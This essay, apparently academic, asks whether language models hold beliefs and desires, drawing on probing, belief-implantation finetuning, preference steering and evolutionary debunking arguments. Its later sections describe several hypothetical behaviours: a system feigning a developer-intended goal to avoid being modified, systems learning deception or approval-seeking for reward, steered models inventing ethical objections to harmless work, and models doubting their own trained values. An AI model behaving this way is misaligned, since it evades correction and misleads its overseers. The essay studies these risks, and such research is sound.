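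Researchers therefore train probes, small separate programs that try to tell from the activations whether the sentence the model is reading is true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet, each to some degree, to count as belief-like:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is logically consistent, gives the same verdict on different wordings of the same claim, and covers combinations such as "A and B".
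- Uniformity: one method of decoding works across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way appropriate to a belief, to decide what to write.

Each condition rules out supposed representations of truth that another would wrongly accept. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probes were more than 80 per cent accurate on a set of common facts, but accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence alone is too weak, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" can be about as coherent as one of "this is true". Researchers can test for use by changing the supposed representation of truth and seeing whether the model's answers get worse.

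Herrmann and Levinstein start from true beliefs for two main reasons. If beliefs help to explain why a model performs well, many of them should be true. It is also hard to begin interpreting a model without assuming that it is right about obvious things, as Davidson said of interpreting people. They considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable given the training data, but that is much harder to test. Once a method works on obvious truths, they hope to use it to find false beliefs too.

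This is a sensible way to calibrate an instrument, but if researchers select a representation because it is accurate, its accuracy is no evidence that training produces true beliefs. A system with systematically false beliefs would fail the first condition.

### Sentences in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have an easier case to make about language agents, which store their observations and goals as English sentences. They argue that these agents have beliefs and desires on most theories, including the representational theory many philosophers prefer. In Jerry Fodor's version, beliefs and desires are states that have meaning, cause behaviour, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. The sentences in the agent's memory seem to meet all three conditions.

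A few theories cast doubt on whether language agents have beliefs and desires. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that believing involves dispositions to have conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that can't feel pleasure has no desires. And if beliefs must have the functional organisation that psychologists find in people, language agents may not have them.

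Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that their argument would also imply that fictional characters have beliefs. A novelist might give her characters detailed beliefs and desires and work out what each would do, but the characters don't really believe anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a character is like a marionette, because any explanation of what it does includes someone else's thoughts about its doing it. This reply may also count against language agents, since the underlying language model works out what a person with a given description would do, much as the novelist does. They can answer that a language model alone may not have stable enough desires to be an agent. But if the model has its own beliefs about what the character will do, the comparison with a puppeteer is harder to reject.

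An agent also may not believe everything its file contains. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) points out that a model may act on a claim either because it believes the claim or because it is going along with what it was told, and that behaviour alone can't distinguish the two.

### Changing a belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to distinguish them by testing false beliefs under pressure. They implanted 24 false claims in the model Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. In one method, they stated the claim persuasively in the prompt. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true.

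Both methods affected tasks that never mentioned the claim. In one such task, Slocum and colleagues asked a model to write code for a smart oven after it had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. But when they challenged the models, those given the claim only in a prompt often gave it up, whereas the trained ones usually defended it. The training worked less well for absurd claims. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, this state meets the use condition in one setting but does badly on coherence.

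As a side effect of the method, the model tended to bring up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions unless the researchers mixed in ordinary web pages and marked the invented documents with a tag.

An experiment on whether beliefs and desires can be separated has to check whether changing beliefs also changes desires. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) comes closer to doing this. Models trained to believe they were worthless expressed needs of their own less often than models trained to believe they had worth. The difference was 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points in four sets of results and 6.9 points in Gemma-4-E4B. Other pairs of negative and positive beliefs had smaller effects. Accuracy on factual questions differed by at most 2.5 points in two models, but in a third it was 1.5 to 5.5 points lower after training on negative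 beliefs.

The training changed a belief and a stated desire together without changing most factual knowledge. The belief and the desire could still be separate states. A person who came to think herself worthless might also ask for less, either because she wanted less or because she thought she didn't deserve more. Some other effects, such as lower confidence and giving up on hard problems, depended only on whether the belief was negative.

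A model's stated beliefs can also differ from its behaviour. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) found that models sometimes changed their stated beliefs without fully acting on them, and sometimes changed their behaviour without revising their stated beliefs. GPT-5 shifted most after debate and persuasion, and Claude 4 Sonnet was more prone to gradual shifts while reading and doing research.

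### Changing the payoffs

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* outlines a devaluation test for language-model agents. The experimenter trains an agent by rewarding its actions, then either sets one reward to zero in a separate phase or tells the agent that the outcome is now worthless. An agent could solve such a simple task in many ways, so the proposal relies on interventions inside the model as well as on the agent's behaviour.

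Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, varied payoffs on a larger scale. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked for 16 answers, some of them probabilities and the rest decisions under different payoffs. The same belief should lead to different decisions as the payoffs change. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of disease at 0.25. If missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, the model should order a test only when the chance is above 1/3, so it shouldn't order one for this patient. If missing a case is four times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/5, so it should.

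Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number for each case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, these predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding a second hidden number didn't detectably improve the predictions. GPT-5.6 Terra also changed its decisions close to the thresholds that the payoffs implied. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the same decision was presented as a bet.

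This is the clearest evidence that capable models can combine one estimate with different goals without retraining. But the goals came from the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what the models themselves want, if they want anything. Smolin and Wilder also fix the scale of the inferred belief by assuming that a model's reported probabilities match its belief on average. A model like the complacent animal, which believed 0.005 but always reported and acted on 0.05, would appear to believe 0.05.

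The belief may also belong to a particular conversation as much as to the model. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the probabilities the models then reported depended on which piece of reasoning preceded the report. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that, in a simple grid world, editing a model's written reasoning strongly redirected its choices, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive its choice would be had much less effect. But changes in whether the model's stated belief was correct explained only a small part of the changes in its actions, so much of the reasoning's effect did not come from correcting beliefs.

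### Changing a preference

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) addressed desire in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had models choose between pairs of tasks, calculated a utility for each task from the choices, and trained a probe to predict these utilities from the models' activations. The probe yields a direction in activation space, which they call the preference vector. In Gemma-3-27B, they added this vector to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. The probability that the model chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the strongest push against it to about 0.99 with the strongest push towards it. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The method did not produce a comparable effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

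The same vector also separated true statements from false ones. In Gemma, true statements scored about 1.9 standard deviations higher on average. Perhaps the vector represents truth as well as preference, or perhaps a model that plays a helpful assistant simply prefers true statements. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored higher by almost as much. A representation of truth alone shouldn't change with the speaker's aims, so this result favours the second explanation. If that explanation is right, the model has information about which statements are true and can use it for opposite goals. However, a probe trained on the same utilities, but applied to a separate program that only encodes text, also reversed its scores when the prompt ordered lying. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect the wording of the conversation.

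Changing Gemma's preference also changed what it refused and what it said about the facts. Pushing in the positive direction weakened its refusals of harmful requests, and pushing in the negative direction made it refuse some harmless ones. When Gilg and colleagues pushed negatively on a passage in a harmless business scenario, Gemma reported nonexistent ethical problems 49 per cent of the time. When they pushed on a neutral passage elsewhere in the same text instead, it did so 2 per cent of the time.

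*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and claims that one dominant axis represents both what a model treats as good and what it accepts as true. Pushing a model along this axis led it to construct reasons that fitted its verdict, even at the expense of factual accuracy. This is the most direct evidence against a separation between beliefs and desires in language models. But agreeing with a statement is an action as well as a sign of belief, so the axis might represent approval in general, and other representations might still distinguish truth from preference. Gilg and colleagues found that several independent directions track preferences, so one direction that mixes preference with truth doesn't show that they all do.

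Researchers can also alter a model's representation of truth directly. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), shifting activations along a direction that represents truth reversed almost all of the models' true-or-false answers, except in the Qwen model. To show that this changed only a belief, researchers would have to check that the models' preferences stayed the same. *AntiPaSTO* (2026), which describes a method for making models more honest, includes a control of this kind. The model chooses between blue and red as its favourite colour, and it counts as an error if the honesty adjustment changes the answer.

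## On which subjects does success depend on truth?

Slocum and colleagues trained a language model to believe that cakes bake at 450°F. Anyone who acted on that belief would burn a cake and have a reason to give the belief up. But acting on a false belief about who created the world produces no such failure, so people could hold one for thousands of years without finding out that it was false. Plantinga's doubt about evolved beliefs may therefore be justified on some subjects and not on others.

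### The Milvian bridge

Wilkins and Griffiths, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, call any argument that links true belief to success a "Milvian bridge". The name comes from the battle that the emperor Constantine won at Rome's Milvian Bridge in 312, a victory that tradition attributed to the truth of his Christian beliefs. A subject has a Milvian bridge if the facts about it help to explain why beliefs about it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. We can then reasonably trust what our evolved faculties lead us to believe about that subject. To test for a bridge, we can suppose that a belief was false and ask whether acting on it would have brought the same success.

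Success depends on truth when beliefs are about food and predators, at least for creatures that want to live. In Boudry and Vlerick's example, a hominid eats a mushroom because he thinks it is safe, and he benefits only if he is right.

Forming true beliefs may be how a brain increases fitness. Wilkins and Griffiths therefore think the common objection that selection favours fitness rather than truth is like contrasting a means with its end. For comparison, some frogs signal to each other by waving a leg instead of calling. Biologists can ask whether selection favoured leg-waving because it is silent or because other frogs can notice it beside a noisy stream. The frogs that evolved it tend to live by fast, loud streams, which supports the second answer. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favoured leg-waving for being noticeable or for increasing fitness, because being noticeable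 is how it increased fitness.

The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's oxygen but makes up only 2 per cent of its mass, so it presumably does something useful. Wilkins and Griffiths find it hard to see what the basic function of cognition could be other than tracking truth. But a brain could also be useful by linking sounds directly to movements, without forming beliefs. Their case is stronger for creatures that already act on beliefs.

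### A function that often fails

Boucher (2020), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism*, agrees that everyday belief-forming mechanisms probably have the function of producing true beliefs, but denies that this makes them reliable, because something can have a function it rarely performs. For example, the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg, but hardly any sperm do.

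One of Boucher's examples comes from experiments by John Garcia, who fed rats food with a distinctive taste and then made them ill with radiation. The rats avoided that taste afterwards. Wild rats fall ill for many reasons, so they may often be wrong to blame a new food. Suppose the food is to blame one time in ten, and that avoiding it does a rat 1 unit of harm while eating a poisonous food again does 50. Over ten illnesses, avoiding the new food does 10 units of harm and eating it again does 50. The habit benefits rats only because some foods really are poisonous, so it has a Milvian bridge, yet nine in ten of the beliefs behind it are false.

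Sceptics can therefore grant that selection favours true beliefs about everyday things and still say that we have no reason to think most of our beliefs are true. Wilkins and Griffiths might reply that our ancestors put far more resources into their brains than rats do, and so could form more true beliefs. Boucher finds this speculative, because nobody knows how severe the limits on our ancestors were.

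Boucher prefers an answer in the style of the philosopher G. E. Moore. We are more certain that we have hands, and that there are tables and cats, than of any premise in an argument to the contrary. These beliefs don't need evolution to justify them, but evolution can explain why we have so many true beliefs, just as it explains the peacock's tail, which we know about by looking. Boucher admits that there seems to be "something fishy" about calling our beliefs obviously true and then treating their truth as a striking fact that needs explaining, but finds no contradiction in it.

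This is a reasonable reply to a sceptic. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know what selection usually produces, because it assumes that human beliefs turned out well. We can't infer from that how often other creatures' beliefs would turn out well.

### Numbers and theories

If three lions go into a cave and two come out, a man who thinks that three minus two is zero may walk in and be eaten. Van Eyghen and Bennett take opposite sides on religion in a joint article, but both accept that selection favours sound reasoning about the physical world. Bennett includes reasoning about numerical relations in this.

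Arithmetic doesn't quite fit the Milvian test, because we can't make sense of three minus two being anything but one. We have to change the man's belief instead of the facts. If three lions enter a cave and two leave, a man who gets the sum wrong may walk in on the third. Bad sums are therefore dangerous, but this doesn't show that numbers exist. Some philosophers think there are no numbers, so "three minus two is one" is strictly false. Even if they are right, there is still a lion in the cave, and a man who does the sum correctly will stay out. His survival supports what arithmetic implies about lions but leaves open whether numbers exist, much as the fact that Plantinga's tribe successfully avoids tiger-witches leaves open whether witches exist.

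Evolutionary success gives us at most an indirect reason to trust scientific theories, since our distant ancestors did not leave more descendants by using them. Wilkins and Griffiths argue that if we can trust our everyday faculties, we can also rely on them to check data, arguments and new methods, and to find their own faults, such as visual illusions. We can be confident in a theory that passes these checks even if nothing like it ever helped anyone to survive.

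A theory can succeed without being true. Boucher mentions the philosopher Larry Laudan, who collected examples of false theories that were highly successful. Astronomers who believed that the planets circle the earth could still predict fairly well where a planet would appear in the sky, because their theory was roughly right about the directions in which we see the planets, even though it was wrong about what they circle. A successful prediction therefore supports the parts of a theory needed to make it, but may give little support to the rest.

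### Truth, or something like it?

If a false theory can help because it gets certain things right, perhaps truth itself never helps us. Chase Wrenn argues this in *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), using an idea from Stephen Stich.

Stich imagines Harry, whose plane leaves at 7:45 and will crash. If Harry believes that it leaves at 8:45, he will miss it and live. We can define a property that is just like truth except that the 8:45 belief has it and the 7:45 belief doesn't. Harry is better off with beliefs that have this property than with true ones. Stich concludes that truth is less useful than we suppose. Wrenn replies that truth may be useful even if another property is more useful, just as a moped may be a good way to get to work even if there are better ones.

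Evolution gives a further reason to discount the example. A belief-forming mechanism would need information about the crash to give Harry true beliefs except when the truth would kill him. If it had that information, it could give him a true belief about the crash instead, and he would stay at home.

Wrenn's own argument begins with two brands of hammer, one sturdy and blue, the other fragile and yellow. The blue hammers drive nails better, but not because they are blue. He thinks truth, like the colour, does not explain success. A belief is helpful, in the sense used here, if acting on it would achieve the goal it concerns. A true belief may not be helpful. Someone who rightly believes that aspirin will cure her headache will fail to cure it if her aspirin bottle contains sugar pills.

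Suppose 100 people act on their beliefs. Eighty have true beliefs, and 72 of them succeed. The other 20 have false beliefs, and two of them succeed by luck. The success rate is 90 per cent for people with true beliefs and 10 per cent for people with false ones. But all 74 people with helpful beliefs succeed, whether their beliefs are true or false. Once we know that a belief is helpful, learning that it is also true doesn't change the probability of success. Wrenn concludes that truth is only a sign of what helps us.

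But Wrenn defines helpfulness by success. Sturdiness would fail the same test, because once we know that a hammer would drive in the nail, learning that it is sturdy adds nothing. Yet he agrees that sturdiness makes hammers useful. He anticipates the objection that helpfulness is an artificial property, and replies that truth is no less artificial, since our beliefs about water, prime numbers and Socrates are connected to their subjects in very different ways. Even if he is right, that doesn't explain why sturdiness should count as a cause of success when truth does not.

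### Religion

Wilkins and Griffiths find no Milvian bridge for religion, because none of the leading explanations of how religious belief evolved depends on its truth. One explanation is that religious commitment is hard to fake, so it shows other group members that someone deserves their support. Constantine's Christian battle standard would then have helped him by showing his mostly Christian troops that he was on their side. Another is that people readily see a hidden agent behind events because missing a real one was worse than imagining one. Wilkins and Griffiths add that the lack of a Milvian bridge doesn't disprove religion or weaken any independent reasons for believing in it.

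Helen De Cruz objects in *Is the spell broken?* (Cognition and Culture) that if such arguments succeed against religion, they should succeed against every other kind of belief, even the belief that one has hands. People have refined both scientific and religious ideas over many generations. One answer, suggested by the Milvian test, is that refinement makes ideas truer only if true ideas are more likely to survive it. A planet that appears in the wrong place counts against a theory of the planets, but it is hard to think of similar evidence against a doctrine about the afterlife.

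Van Eyghen tries to explain how true spiritual beliefs could help people survive and reproduce. If there is a spiritual world, he argues, people with roughly true beliefs about it will deal with God more successfully, just as people with an accurate map find their way more easily, a comparison he takes from the philosopher William Alston. A good God would guide them to a less selfish and more loving life. They would flourish, and people who flourish tend to live longer and have more chances to raise children.

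Bennett replies that failing to see a lion does harm immediately, whereas worshipping the wrong god does no harm until the afterlife, after the worshipper has had children. We also couldn't tell whether true religious beliefs make people flourish unless we already knew which ones were true. Buddhists, Hindus and Christians all flourish, although their beliefs contradict one another.

In response, Van Eyghen gives up specific doctrines, such as that Jesus was the Son of God, and defends only general beliefs, such as that God is loving. He admits that believers may benefit from friends at church and close families, but thinks there is too little evidence that these explain the whole benefit. Bennett answers that Van Eyghen assumes God exists and wants people to flourish, which is the sort of belief Van Eyghen set out to defend. General beliefs are also too vague to support a religion, since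 they leave out what God wants people to do.

Bennett has the stronger argument. Van Eyghen shows that true beliefs would be useful if there were a God who helped those who held them, but not that the benefits believers enjoy would disappear if there were no God.

### Morality

Darwin thought that if people lived exactly as hive-bees do, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. If so, what seems right to us depends on how our ancestors lived. In 2006, Sharon Street turned this kind of worry into a dilemma for moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes.

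Realists have to say whether natural selection pushed our moral beliefs towards the truth. If it didn't, our moral beliefs could be mostly true only by a remarkable coincidence. If it did, realists need to explain why, presumably by saying that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors to reproduce. A simpler explanation is that parents who thought they ought to care for their children did so, and more of their children survived, whether or not the thought was true. Dale and Saad (2024) explain in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that Street preferred constructivism, the view that moral facts are whatever a certain procedure would produce from people's actual moral attitudes.

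The realist David Enoch replied that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that promote survival, so it favours beliefs that promote something good, and we should expect many of them to be true. Bennett calls this circular, because Enoch relies on one moral belief to defend the others. Erik Wielenberg replies that Enoch only needs to show that evolution doesn't undermine our moral beliefs, not to give new reasons for holding them.

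Wielenberg's point is fair, since we also have to rely on our senses when we defend them. But Enoch's argument still doesn't meet the Milvian test, because he explains how moral beliefs could match the moral truth without that truth contributing to their success. If survival had been worthless, our ancestors would have valued it just as much, and those who did would have left just as many descendants.

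### Do desires have anything to track?

Wilkins and Griffiths note that arguments like Street's do not work against people who think moral judgements express allegiance to a norm rather than state facts. Desires are similar, because a desire cannot be correct or incorrect unless there are facts about what is worth wanting. Selection favours some desires over others only for their effects on behaviour, so it would equally favour a different desire with the same effects.

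Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI, make a similar claim about machines. They argue that feedback from the world corrects a system's wrong predictions but doesn't determine its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. A fault in reasoning that makes a system worse at astronomy will probably make it worse at economics too, so errors in many subjects create pressure to remove the fault, but a system may be excellent at both subjects without caring about people.

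Different final goals can also produce the same behaviour in training. Suppose developers want a system to make diamonds. A system that wants only to calculate the digits of pi will also make diamonds if it realises that its developers will change it otherwise. Its belief is true and only its desire is unusual, so this isn't quite an offsetting pair. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) likewise warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that systems could learn to act deceptively for higher reward. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares predicts that once systems' abilities work well far beyond their training conditions, their alignment with the goals people meant them to have will fail to carry over.

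Critics answer that training rewards more than correct predictions. If developers also score how a system treats people, the system loses points for a bad goal just as it does for a false belief. The feedback can become more detailed as the system improves. For example, a system that has learned never to lie might learn from further examples that it may lie to protect someone from a murderer. Beren Millidge goes further and argues that alignment probably generalises better than capabilities do.

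Suppose developers train robots in 1,000 rooms, each with a coin at one end. The coin is on the right in 990 rooms and on the left in ten.

| Robot | What it believes | What it wants | Score in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeker | The coin is wherever it sees it | The coin | 1,000 |
| Right-goer | The coin is wherever it sees it | To reach the right-hand end | 990 |
| Assumer | The coin is always on the right | The coin | 990 |

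The critics are correct that training rewards some goals over others, since the seeker outscores the right-goer. But if the coin had been on the right in every room, all three would have scored 1,000. So training can leave both false beliefs and unintended goals uncorrected.

The difference between the robots appears later, when nobody is scoring them. In a room with the coin on the left, the assumer goes right and finds no coin, which is evidence that its belief was false. If it can still learn, it will start to look for the coin. The right-goer also goes right, and gets what it wanted. An agent can correct its beliefs by learning from its own failures, but it judges success by its final goal, so correcting that goal takes someone else's judgement. This seems the most defensible version of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. It applies only to beliefs whose truth affects success. The assumer could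 be wrong for ever about who made the coins, because that belief doesn't affect whether it finds them.

It also helps explain why supervision matters. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes reconciles Soares with his critics partly by distinguishing closely supervised systems from more autonomous ones, and he ends up mostly pessimistic.

### When the scorer is wrong

Supervision helps only if the supervisors judge well. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that people who grade AI systems don't always recognise good behaviour, and so systematically select for the wrong thing. A well-aligned system probably wouldn't always tell its graders what they most wanted to hear.

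Suppose graders mark a program's answers to 100 questions but are wrong about five of them. A program that always gives the true answer scores 95, and one that always gives the answer the graders believe scores 100. A program could score 100 either by sharing the graders' five false beliefs and trying to answer truthfully, or by knowing the truth and wanting the graders' approval. The answers are the same in both cases, so the graders can't tell which program they have.

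Other tasks might favour one of these programs over the other. If one of the five questions is about how much weight a beam can carry, and the programs also have to design bridges that stay up, the one with the false belief will lose points on the bridges. The program that knows the truth and wants approval will do well at both tasks. So the more often false beliefs make a system fail, the more likely mistaken graders are to distort its goals rather than its beliefs.

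### Doubts about where values came from

Dale and Saad consider how debunking arguments might affect the values of AI systems. They adapt an example from Richard Joyce, in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learn that someone gave you a pill that caused this belief. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If evolution has given us values in much the same way, developers may pass our errors on to their systems.

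A capable system might also apply the argument to its own values, since people shaped them and people often influence others' values for reasons unrelated to truth. Dale and Saad doubt that developers could prevent this by removing the argument from the training data, since its premises would be scattered throughout. Training a system to accept only good debunking arguments is risky. A system that learned to reject favouritism towards our own species because it originated in tribalism might go on to reject the importance of friends and family.

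They conclude that it is safer for systems to change their values too little than too much, because responding wrongly to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while responding correctly wouldn't make a dangerous one safe. They suggest giving power to a group of AIs with very different outlooks, which could act only if most or all of them agreed. They accept that this would work badly for some tasks, such as motorway driving, where doing nothing is dangerous.

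Dale and Saad point out that a debunking argument needn't be sound to change a system's values. But it has the most force against a system that treats its values as beliefs about what is good, because learning where a belief came from can be a reason to doubt it. The right-goer could learn that it wants to reach the right-hand end only because most of the coins happened to be there, and still want to go right.
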